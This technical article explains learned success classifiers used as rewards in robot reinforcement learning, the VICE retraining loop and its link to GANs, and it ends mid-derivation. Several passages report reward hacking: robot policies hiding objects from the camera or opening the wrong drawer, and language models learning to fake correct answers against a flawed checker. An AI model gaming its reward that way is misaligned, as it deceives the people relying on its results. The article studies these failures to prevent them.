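# Retraining success classifiers with the policy's own states as negative examples

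## Success classifiers as rewards and how policies exploit them

Retraining a success classifier on the policy's own states is a reinforcement learning technique used mostly with robots. It applies when nobody has written a formula for the reward and a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task supplies it instead. Agents trained this way often learn to reach states that the classifier mistakes for success. The technique is meant to prevent this by repeatedly training the classifier on the states the agent reaches, using them as negative examples.

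In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a small movement of a gripper. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks the action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The designer specifies the intended behaviour only through this reward, so if it is high in the wrong states, the policy learns the wrong behaviour just as efficiently as it would learn the right one from a good reward.

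### A classifier in place of a reward function

It is hard to write a reward by hand for a robot that works from a camera, because the program must first work out from the pixels where everything is. Engineers have often got around this by adding sensors, but each new task needs its own. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) mentions thermal cameras for tracking fluids and accelerometers for reading the state of a door.

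A success example is a state or image, supplied by a user, that shows the task accomplished, such as a mug standing on its coaster. A success classifier is a model that estimates the probability p(s) that a state s is a success. Engineers train it as a binary classifier, with label 1 on the success examples and label 0 on a set of failures, and then derive the reward from its output. A classifier can also represent goals that no single image can. In one task set by Singh and colleagues, a robot had to push a book into any free slot on a shelf, and the success examples showed the book in different slots.

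The usual reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, r(s) = log p(s). One reason comes from theory. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, treat success as an event that happens or fails to happen at each time step, and set the reward at a step equal to the log-probability of the event. Logarithms turn products into sums, so over a whole attempt

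r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = log(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T).

The total reward is then the log-probability that the event occurs at every step, and a policy that maximises reward is one that makes success probable. (Fu and colleagues also derive a version for an event that need occur only once, which suits most tasks better. It combines the same probabilities differently over time.)

The other, practical reason for using the logarithm is that a classifier's probabilities are all tiny far from the goal, and the differences between them barely guide a learning algorithm. Suppose the probability is 0.0001 at the start of a task and 0.01 halfway through. It has risen by less than 0.01, but its natural logarithm has risen by 4.6. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often increase smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, so the reward guides the policy before it has ever succeeded.

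Taking the logarithm does not correct the classifier's mistakes. It preserves the order of the states, so a failure that the classifier scores at 0.99 still gets a higher reward than a real success scored at 0.9. To limit the effect of such mistakes, *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses the probability itself as the reward when it is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. This removes the reward for failures scored below the threshold, but failures scored above it are still rewarded.

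### Where the failures in the training set come from

Users can easily give examples of success. Examples of failure are harder to provide because there are endlessly many ways to fail at a task, and Xie and colleagues remark that collecting them is time-consuming and counter-intuitive for an ordinary user. One easy way to get failure examples is to run a random policy. Fu and colleagues did this for their baseline, using the states the policy visited as negatives, in equal number to the successes.

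The alternative is to collect failures deliberately. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), operators steered the robot through the task and pressed a button when it was complete; every image without a button press counted as a failure. For some tasks, they also added images that the classifier had got wrong. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method, uses roughly 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. The classifier is then frozen and supplies the reward while the policy trains.

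Training on such a set constrains the classifier's output only near the data. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) gives a simple example from a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal region up and to the right. The baseline methods learned reward models that kept rewarding movement up and to the right beyond the goal.

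These extrapolated scores need not be too high on average for a policy to exploit them. If half were too high and half too low, a policy that maximises reward would still end up in states with scores that are too high, because maximising reward selects for them. More data helps, but Singh and colleagues hold that only negatives covering the entire state space would rule the problem out. Their robot's camera image had 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers per state, so no operator will cover that space by hand.

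Results with frozen classifiers have often been poor. In a simulated task set by Fu and colleagues, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point three metres away. When trained on the frozen classifier, it finished 2.71 metres from the goal on average, and under the event-occurs-once version of the reward it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than where it started. Singh and colleagues gave a real robot arm 80 success examples for each of three tasks (pushing a mug, draping a cloth and shelving a book), and the policies trained on a frozen classifier succeeded in 0% of trials on all three. A 0% success rate doesn't establish that a policy exploited the classifier, because a classifier that gave the same low score everywhere would also leave the robot with nothing to learn from. Distinguishing these two causes requires comparing the learned reward with the true outcome.

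### False positives, false negatives and exploitation

A false positive is a state that the classifier scores as a success although the task is not done. A false negative is a real success that the classifier scores as a failure. A policy exploits the classifier when it earns high learned reward by reaching false positives.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut, using a frozen vision-language model (a network that takes images and text together) to judge success. The predicted reward climbed during training, but the robot never completed the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found the same pattern in three games, where agents trained on a frozen reward model earned increasing predicted reward while their actual scores collapsed.

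It need not go wrong from the beginning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, trained a simulated robot on a fixed reward model and tracked three quantities:

- the false-positive rate, which is the share of true failures that the model accepts as successes;
- precision, the share of accepted attempts that are true successes;
- recall, the share of true successes that the model accepts.

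The policy's true success rate rose from about 55% to 70% over the first 300 or so updates, then stopped rising and eventually declined, while the success rate according to the reward model stayed at its ceiling. Meanwhile, the false-positive rate had risen from about 0.08 to about 0.3, even though the reward model had not changed. All three rates depend on which states the policy visits, and training changes the mix of those states, so an error rate measured before training applies only to the earlier mix.

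A policy has no incentive to visit false negatives, so it cannot exploit them, but they deny reward to successful behaviour. In another run, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter model with a low false-positive rate but a recall of only 0.7 to 0.8, and the policy did not improve. Any remedy that works by lowering scores risks creating more false negatives.

### Which false positives a policy can reach

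Many false positives are harmless because the policy cannot trigger them. Some pattern of static would probably score 0.99 on almost any image classifier, but no movement of a robot arm will put that pattern in front of the camera. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on automatic checkers for language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) count a false positive as exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

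The cleanest experiment on this point also uses language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with an otherwise correct checker altered to accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker, because the model had learned to write code-like text with an invented result. When the checker accepted the trigger word only half the time, this harm did not occur, because the word then gave too little advantage over honest answers. Complete collapse can also follow from a very low initial false-positive rate, so the frequency of an error before training is a poor guide to how common it will become.

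A formula makes the two conditions explicit. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, consider a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the policy it started as. If π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces a course of events τ, the best policy under this trade-off is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

The first factor is reachability, because if the starting policy never produces τ, no score can make the trained policy produce it. The second factor is the score. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over everything the starting policy does. The formula is a first approximation for a full neural network, because real training also creates new behaviour. A policy that explores widely can therefore find false positives that its starting version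 never produced.

A false positive can therefore spread even if it scores below real success, as long as it outscores the ordinary failures that make up most early attempts. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot told to open the middle of three drawers. Their frozen reward model gave average scores of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 to all attempts together. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, while policies trained on the simulator's true completion signal stayed at 10%.

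The usual test of a classifier would have missed this. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, which looks respectable. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was higher because it included failures that were easier to distinguish from successes, but wrong-drawer failures were the one kind that training would make more common.

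### Three exploits in pictures

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) shows what exploitation looks like. Its fixed reward model learned from images annotated with the true reward and predicted a reward value from camera images. It was therefore not strictly a success classifier, but a policy can exploit its errors in the same way.

In the first task, a two-legged figure had to walk. The policy learned to hold a walking pose without moving, and the model kept predicting high reward. In the second, a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object. The arm dropped it, but the gripper was out of the camera's view by then, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the third, the arm had to stack one cube on another, and the policy placed the arm so that it hid all the objects from the camera.

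The training data included many kinds of failure, because Xu and Denil had collected their annotated images from policies at every stage of learning, from random to expert. But all of those policies were learning from the true reward, which does not push an arm towards blocking the camera. Such states become common only once a policy trains on the flawed model. On the walking task, Xu and Denil also tried taking the lowest prediction from several separately trained models, but the policy still deteriorated after improving for a while.

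One possible remedy is to take the negative examples from the policy that exploits the classifier. VICE, a method by Fu and colleagues, adds the states the current policy reaches to the classifier's training set as failures, then retrains the classifier before the policy continues. A false positive that the policy has found should then lose its high score, even if no one foresaw it.

*SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, offers retraining on the policy's own states as an alternative to hand-picked failures. *PAKT* keeps its classifier frozen and relies on well-chosen near misses, while *EvoHIL* (2026) keeps updating its classifier during training and provisionally counts states as failures if the operator has not confirmed them. Lowering the scores of states the policy has just visited might teach the classifier to recognize success, or it might only correct one error and leave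 the policy to exploit another.

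## The retraining loop and the VICE experiments

VICE assigns a failure label to the states the policy reaches, without anyone checking them. These states are called policy negatives. The retraining loop alternates between improving the policy and retraining the classifier on these negatives. A classifier trained this way to distinguish supplied examples from the policy's own output is called a discriminator.

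### One round of the loop

Fu and colleagues begin with the success examples, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Logistic regression trains the discriminator to output 1 for the success examples and 0 for the new recordings.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using a reward computed from the new discriminator.

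The next round starts with the updated policy, which visits somewhat different states. In two of the three VICE experiments, the loop ran for 1,000 rounds, with 10,000 new samples per round.

When a policy state is used as a negative example, its logistic regression loss is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's score for that state. A score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11, while a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, more than forty times as much. The largest corrections therefore fall on high-scoring states that the policy visits often, such as exploited false positives. Real successes that the policy has reached are penalised in the same way. Only the success examples help the classifier tell the two apart, because they raise the scores of similar states again.

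In the theory behind VICE, a label of 0 means that the policy produced the state, not that the state is a failure. Fu and colleagues fit a probability model, p(s, a | e = 1), of the states and actions at which the success event e occurs. Fitting it by maximum likelihood raises the model's probability at the success examples and lowers it wherever the model currently places probability. The lowering step needs samples from the model. The policy's role is to produce these samples, which are labelled 0, much as the generator does in a generative adversarial network.

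The method also matches the theory only approximately. The derivation assumes a fixed distribution over states, but a real policy visits different states as it learns. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their negatives are therefore biased samples of the distribution the theory assumes.

### Success at every step or at least once

The reward in VICE is the log-probability of the success event, but someone still has to decide when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues call each choice a query. The ALL query asks for the event at every time step, which suits a task like balancing on a unicycle. The ANY query asks for it at least once, which suits reaching a goal. (There is also an AT query, for a task that must be complete at one particular time.)

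Under ALL, the log-probabilities of the separate steps simply add up. ANY needs a recursion. If p_t is the probability of the event at step t, and q_t is the probability that it happens at step t or later, then

q_t = p_t + (1 − p_t) · q_{t+1}.

Either the event happens now, or it fails to happen now and happens later. The policy then maximises log q₁.

The two queries can rank the same behaviour differently. Suppose one attempt has event probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 over three steps, and another has 0.4 throughout. ALL multiplies the probabilities within each attempt, giving 0.009 and 0.064, so it ranks the steady attempt higher. ANY gives 0.919 and 0.784, so it ranks the first attempt higher because of its single step at 0.9.

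Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. They wrote the event probabilities by hand, so the test used no classifier. The block's average distance from the target was nearly the same under both queries (0.59 for ALL and 0.61 for ANY), but its closest approach was nearer under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36).

ANY looks riskier than ALL when the probabilities come from a flawed classifier. Under ANY, a single step scored at 0.99 raises the probability for the whole attempt to at least 0.99, so a policy needs to reach a false positive only once, whereas under ALL it has to stay there. The frozen classifier's results on the ant task fit this explanation, since the ant ended farther from its goal under ANY than under ALL. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were five runs of each and their results varied widely. When VICE supplied the reward,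 the choice of query made almost no difference, with the ant finishing 0.62 metres from its goal under ANY and 0.64 under ALL.

### Why the reward is f and not D

An ordinary classifier network would output D directly. VICE builds it from two parts, which Singh and colleagues write as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The program can compute this from the policy, so only the function f has to be learned. In the off-policy version, f is a network that takes only the camera image as input.

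D would be a poor measure of success by itself, because it also depends on how likely the policy was to choose the action it took. In a state where exp(f) is 0.5, D is 0.5 if the policy had a probability of 0.5 of choosing that action. If the probability was only 0.1, D is 0.83, even though the state is no closer to success.

A little algebra separates the parts. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp(f)/π, and taking logarithms gives

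log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Fu and colleagues give the left-hand side as the reward. Singh and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that adds −log π(a|s) to every reward as a bonus for varied behaviour. If they supply only f, the algorithm maximises f − log π, as the theory requires. Supplying the whole left-hand side would count the bonus twice. In theory, f also converges to the log-probability of success, so the reward keeps its original meaning.

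### Reusing old experience

The 2018 version of VICE is on-policy, which means each update uses only attempts by the current policy. The ant and pushing tasks each used ten million samples, from 1,000 rounds of 10,000. A simulator can generate that many, but a physical robot would take too long.

Singh and colleagues therefore made the method off-policy. Soft actor-critic keeps past experience in a replay buffer and draws training batches from it, so each robot movement contributes to many updates. The switch required two changes to the discriminator's training.

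The first concerns the negatives, which now come from the replay buffer and so include states reached by earlier policies. Strictly, each one should carry an importance weight, a factor that corrects for how much more or less often the current policy would visit it. Singh and colleagues leave the weights out, citing earlier work on adversarial imitation that had managed without them. (The old negatives also have a use, since they remind the classifier of false positives it has already corrected.)

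The other change is that the program samples an action from the current policy for each success example. The formula for D needs an action as well as a state, and a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't come with an action. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes no difference at convergence, because by then the policy acts as an expert would. Earlier in training it is an approximation, but a convenient one, because the actions in both the success examples and the negatives come from the policy or its recent versions, so the two sets differ mainly in their states.

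The buffer stores states and actions without rewards, and the program recomputes f whenever it draws a batch. So once retraining lowers the score of a false positive, every stored visit to that state loses its reward immediately.

The discriminator also needs to change at a suitable pace. In simulation, Singh and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 discriminator updates for every 1,000 steps of experience, and 10 worked well in nearly every case.

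### The 2018 results in simulation

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to move through a small maze, and the policy received a 64-by-64-pixel image of it from above. Ant was the crawling task with a goal three metres away, and in Pusher a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal position. On each task, they compared VICE with a frozen classifier with random-policy negatives and a true binary reward that was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs under the ALL query, so lower is better.

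| Task | Success states supplied | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the frozen classifier on all three tasks. On Pusher, the runs of each method differed by only about 0.01, so the gap is clear. The gap on Ant is also large compared with the spread between runs. On Maze, the gap is 0.15, while the spread was 0.29 for the frozen classifier and 0.19 for VICE, so five runs are weak evidence that VICE is better there.

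VICE also beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher, which is more surprising. It probably won by giving the agent more guidance, since it can't be more accurate than the true reward. The true reward is binary and stays at 0 until the agent happens to reach the goal region, whereas the discriminator's score tends to rise along the way. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the arm, the cylinder and the goal.

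This complicates the comparison with the frozen classifier, which may have failed because it gave the policy too little guidance, not because the policy exploited it. VICE would improve the results in either case. Fu and colleagues measured the policies' final distance to the goal, which isn't enough to determine how often either classifier was wrong.

The baseline was also weak. A policy that acts at random rarely comes close to finishing a task, so its states include few of the near misses that are most useful for training a classifier. VICE's negatives came from an improving policy, were far more numerous, and kept changing, so comparing them with random-policy negatives can't show whether the benefit came from the negatives themselves or from continual retraining. A useful control would be to train a classifier on all the negatives collected by the end of a VICE run, freeze it, and use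 it to train a new policy from scratch. If that policy did as well as VICE, the benefit would come from having good negatives, and continual retraining would just be one way to get them.

### The 2019 results on a real robot

Singh and colleagues added human labels to the loop. At fixed intervals, the user labels the highest-scoring state reached since the last query as a success or a failure. This targets false positives efficiently, because a state with a low score can't be one. They had tried querying the states where the classifier was least certain, a standard approach in active learning, but found that it didn't work very well.

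The experiments compared four methods on the mug, cloth and book tasks, each with 80 success images. The methods were a frozen classifier, a classifier updated only with the user's answers, VICE alone, and VICE combined with the questions. Each figure is the success rate of a trained policy over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Frozen classifier | Human labels only | VICE only | VICE and human labels |
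|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combined method learned pushing in about 90 minutes, shelving in three hours and draping in four. These runs took between 6,200 and 25,000 steps of experience, compared with ten million samples for the harder tasks in 2018.

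On the pushing task, VICE labelled thousands of states automatically but failed completely, while 25 labels from a person got the robot to a 60% success rate. On the bookshelf task, the automatic labels worked better than the human ones. Neither source of labels was reliable alone, but the robot succeeded every time when the two were combined.

When the user answers "yes", the combined method adds the state to the success examples. It adds nothing after a "no", because the state is already in the replay buffer as a negative. The human labels could therefore improve on VICE alone only by supplying more successes, not by pointing out false positives. This suggests that VICE alone fell short on the pushing task because it had too few success examples, a problem perhaps made worse by the loop labelling the robot's own successes as failures.

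Some caution is needed with these numbers. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of around 70%. Training also varies from run to run, as the simulated experiments in the same paper demonstrate. There, Singh and colleagues gave each method ten success images and trained it five times per task:

- In a simulated version of the mug task, VICE succeeded in all five runs with or without human labels, while the frozen classifier and the true binary reward each succeeded in only some.
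- When the task was to open a cabinet door, VICE alone succeeded in some runs and failed in others. With human labels it reached nearly 100% across the runs.
- In a task of lifting a tennis ball, VICE with human labels was again clearly the best, and VICE alone did slightly better than human labels alone.

The pattern is the same as on the real robot, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But these experiments also measured only task success. Tracking the false-positive rate during retraining would have given the most direct evidence of whether the loop removes false positives.

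### Robot learning after VICE

Robotics researchers were still using the loop in 2023, when *REBOOT* applied it to dexterous manipulation on a real robot, with goal images as positives and states from the replay buffer as negatives. To speed up learning, the system started with a buffer full of data from other tasks and objects. But a classifier trained from scratch learns to give almost all of that older data a negligible reward, so the policy learns little from it. *REBOOT* also found training unstable without strong regularisation to keep the classifier's output smooth.

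*Self-Improving Robots* (2023) took its positive examples from the last few states of each human demonstration, so nobody had to photograph goals separately. It used VICE instead of directly imitating the demonstrated actions because the best actions for a person steering a robot by remote control may differ from the best actions for a neural network. Since the policy only has to match the final states, it can learn a different way to reach them.

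By 2024 the retraining loop was becoming optional. *SERL* includes VICE in its software but used ordinary binary classifiers for its own image-based tasks, routing a cable and moving an object between bins. The resulting policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, went further with frozen classifiers. A typical training set had 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which an operator could collect in about five minutes. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. The policies reached 100% success on every task, including fitting a memory module and assembling a shelf, and most needed no more than two and a half hours of training.

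The same kind of reward produced 0% on all three of Singh and colleagues' tasks, but HIL-SERL differs in several other ways. It starts from a vision network pretrained on a large image collection, and its negatives come from a person attempting the task. It also gives the policy 20 to 30 demonstrations, and an operator takes over when the robot goes astray. The demonstrations and corrections keep the policy near states that people would visit, which is where the classifier has training data. HIL-SERL therefore shows that a frozen classifier can be good enough under human supervision, though a policy exploring alone might still reach states that the classifier gets wrong.

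Other systems have adopted similar methods. *HACTS* (2025), a remote-control system for robots, used 200 positives and around 1,000 negatives for the task of closing a rubbish bin. *PAKT* gives a reward only when its classifier's score exceeds 0.85. In *WoVR+* (2026), annotators mark the first moment of success in each successful recording. Every frame from then on is a positive, while earlier frames and all frames from failed attempts are negatives. The classifier then stays frozen while the policy trains inside a world model, a network that simulates what the cameras would see.

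*GroundedDream* (2026), which also trains policies in a world model, reports the error rate that the VICE experiments lack. Its classifier judged 468 of 500 recorded simulator attempts correctly, or 93.6%. It missed 8 of the 276 successes, so the other 24 errors were false positives. Despite its high overall accuracy, the classifier therefore accepted about 11% of the 224 failures. This false-positive rate could rise once a policy trains on the classifier.

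Some groups have replaced the separate classifier for each task with one large reward model for many tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) is a vision-language model of this kind. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, its training data combines natural failures, counterfactual negatives and examples of partial progress. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a rival model, tested RoboReward in live training on a real robot. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot was handling the wrong object. The policy trained on these scores learned to drop corn into various parts of a dish rack instead of a pot.

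Robometer's policies performed 55% better after 10,000 steps, but its model has a similar weakness. Its published recipe ends an attempt and counts it as a success once the predicted probability exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied that test to their drawer task, it accepted 73% of the real successes and 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer, so even a large collection of failures gathered in advance evidently misses some kinds of failure.

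*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) tries to fill such gaps by adapting a reward model with failures from the target task. It compares four sources of failures: a person acting them out by moving the robot's arm, the policy's own attempts, videos of people, and simulated versions of the scene. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a near miss can get a different score from an attempt in which the robot never moved. VICE also uses the policy's own attempts, but in this paper people have checked the labels.

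The retraining loop can also use checked labels. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a reward model on a policy's attempts, each labelled with its true final outcome (success or failure), and adapts the model alongside the policy. From any point in an attempt, the model predicts the probability of eventual success. This avoids labelling real successes as failures, but it requires the true outcome of each attempt, and success classifiers exist because that is usually hard to get.

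*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) presents a method that adapts its reward using occasional human guidance. Across six real-robot tasks, the method required 28% less human effort than strong baselines, and its performance dropped 47.6% less under difficult changes in conditions.

*EvoHIL* is the closest of these recent systems to the original loop. Frames that its operator confirms become positives, and all others stay provisional negatives, even if the classifier itself has just scored them as successes and paid a reward for them. The classifier can therefore never add to its own positives. Several safeguards slow it down:

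- A reward requires a score above 0.95 on two consecutive frames, unless the operator has confirmed the success.
- A retrained classifier goes into use only if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) exceeds 0.92 on held-out data.
- Each accepted update moves the working classifier only a tenth of the way towards the new one.

EvoHIL also leaves old rewards in the replay buffer unchanged, whereas Singh and colleagues recompute them. Fixed rewards keep the learning algorithm's past data stable, but a false positive rewarded early in training keeps its reward until it leaves the buffer.

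The researchers changed the scene several times during training on two tasks, pushing a sweet and stowing a medicine box. By the end, the retrained classifier agreed with the operator's confirmations about 96% of the time on the pushing task and 91% on the stowing task, while the original frozen classifier had fallen to about 46% and 40%. Under altered lighting, the robot succeeded in 93% and 73% of attempts with the complete system, compared with 70% and 47% without the updating reward.

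The agreement figures use the same labels as training, so they count an unconfirmed success as a failure. The experiments tested changes in the scene, which can make a classifier fail even if no policy is exploiting it. They are good evidence that retraining helps a classifier keep up with new conditions, but much weaker evidence that it stops a policy from finding new false positives.

Some developers have removed the classifier. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) fine-tunes robots for delicate work such as inserting plugs, where the gripper or the part itself often blocks the camera's view of the result. The paper describes image classifiers as too unreliable for this, so a person labels the outcome of each attempt.

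## The link to generative adversarial training

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to produce realistic images by training two neural networks against each other. The retraining loop has the same structure, with a policy in place of the image generator. The mathematics is simple enough that we can work out the score a retrained classifier gives to a success, which depends on the policy as well as on the task.

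A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator, which takes an image and outputs D, the estimated probability that the image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise D on training images and lower it on generated ones, and updating the generator so that its images get a higher D. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a competition between counterfeiters and police, in which each side improves in response to the other.

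| Generative adversarial network | Retraining loop |
|---|---|
| Generator | Policy |
| Training images | Success examples |
| Generated images | Policy negatives |
| Discriminator | Success classifier |

The main practical difference is how the generator learns. An image generator can use the discriminator's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would change the score. A policy only outputs actions, and the physical world turns those into images, so there is no gradient from the image back to the action. Instead, the policy receives the score as a reward and learns by trial and error.

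### The optimal discriminator

Let p_E(s) be the share of success examples in state s, and p_π(s) the share of its time that the policy spends there. If each training batch contains equal numbers of both, training the discriminator means maximising

V = Σ_s [ p_E(s) · log D(s) + p_π(s) · log(1 − D(s)) ].

Assume that the network is flexible enough to give every state its own score. Each term of the sum can then be maximised separately, by setting its derivative with respect to D(s) to zero:

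p_E(s) / D(s) − p_π(s) / (1 − D(s)) = 0.

Solving for D(s) gives the optimal discriminator,

D*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_π(s)).

Dividing D* by 1 − D* leaves p_E(s)/p_π(s), which is the density ratio: how frequent a state is among the examples compared with how frequent it is under the policy. The log-odds of the optimal discriminator are therefore the log density ratio,

log D*(s) − log(1 − D*(s)) = log p_E(s) − log p_π(s).

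Researchers still use this identity to estimate density ratios that they cannot compute directly. *DexDICE* (2026), an imitation learning method, trains two discriminators for this purpose.

These formulas contain no term for whether the task is done in state s. Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a coaster, and "mug on coaster" is a single state. All the success examples are in that state, so p_E = 1 there. The table shows how the state's score changes as the policy improves.

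| Share of time the policy spends in the goal state | D* | Log-odds reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The mug is on the coaster in every row, but the reward for having put it there falls to 0. This is still higher than the reward in any other state the policy visits, where p_E = 0 and so D* = 0, which makes the log-odds minus infinity. The policy therefore still gets more reward for staying at the goal, as long as the discriminator still gives low scores to other states.

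The same formula applies to false positives. If a state never occurs among the examples but the policy visits it, even rarely, the optimal score is 0. If it never occurs among the examples and the policy never visits it, both shares are zero and the formula gives no value. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. In theory, then, retraining corrects every false positive the policy visits, with no guarantee for those the policy hasn't reached yet. A real network is also less flexible than the derivation assumes. It gives similar scores to similar images, so it can't always lower the score of a near miss without lowering the score of a success.

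Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what the generator achieves when it plays against an optimal discriminator. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)).

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and infinite if p includes a state that q never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric version that stays finite. It averages the KL divergences of p and q from the distribution halfway between them. Substituting D* into V gives

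V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_E, p_π).

An update that makes the policy harder to distinguish from the examples therefore reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. In the mug example, the divergence falls from 0.53 to 0.22 to 0 across the three rows. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the generator's updates are small enough. Their proof adjusts the distribution directly, but real training adjusts a network's weights, and they acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds in that case.

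### Imitating an expert

Adversarial imitation learning applies the same procedure to demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing a task from start to finish. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a discriminator to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the policy's, and rewarded the policy for behaviour that looked like the expert's.

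GAIL compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γᵗ · P(s_t = s),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. So if the policy's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the policy has learned to act as the expert does, and not merely to pass through the same places.

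Ho and Ermon show that GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures, with an optional bonus for varied actions. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses the same formulation to study imitation with several agents.

The main alternative was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a state the expert never visited, where it has no data on how to recover. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested. Cloning did need fewer demonstrations on one simple reaching task. GAIL's weakness was that it needed about as much practice as training the expert from a true reward.

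Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, concluded from their experiments that most of adversarial imitation's advantage over behavioral cloning comes from matching the states the expert visits. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) leaves out the actions and compares transitions from one state to the next. This is close to what a success classifier does with camera images, although a transition still contains some information about how the expert moved.

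### Recovering a reward from the discriminator

GAIL is designed to produce a policy, and its discriminator is of no further use after training. Inverse reinforcement learning has a different aim, which is to find the reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. A common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the expert follows a trajectory τ (a whole sequence of states and actions) with probability

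p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but the expert sometimes takes worse ones. Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Z is difficult to compute because there are far too many trajectories to add up. An earlier algorithm, guided cost learning, estimates Z from samples. It trains a policy to produce high-reward trajectories and weights each one to correct for how likely the policy was to produce it.

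Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that this algorithm is a GAN with a particular discriminator. If q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ, the discriminator is

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

It has the form of the optimal discriminator, with the learned model in place of the unknown expert distribution. The proof has three steps:

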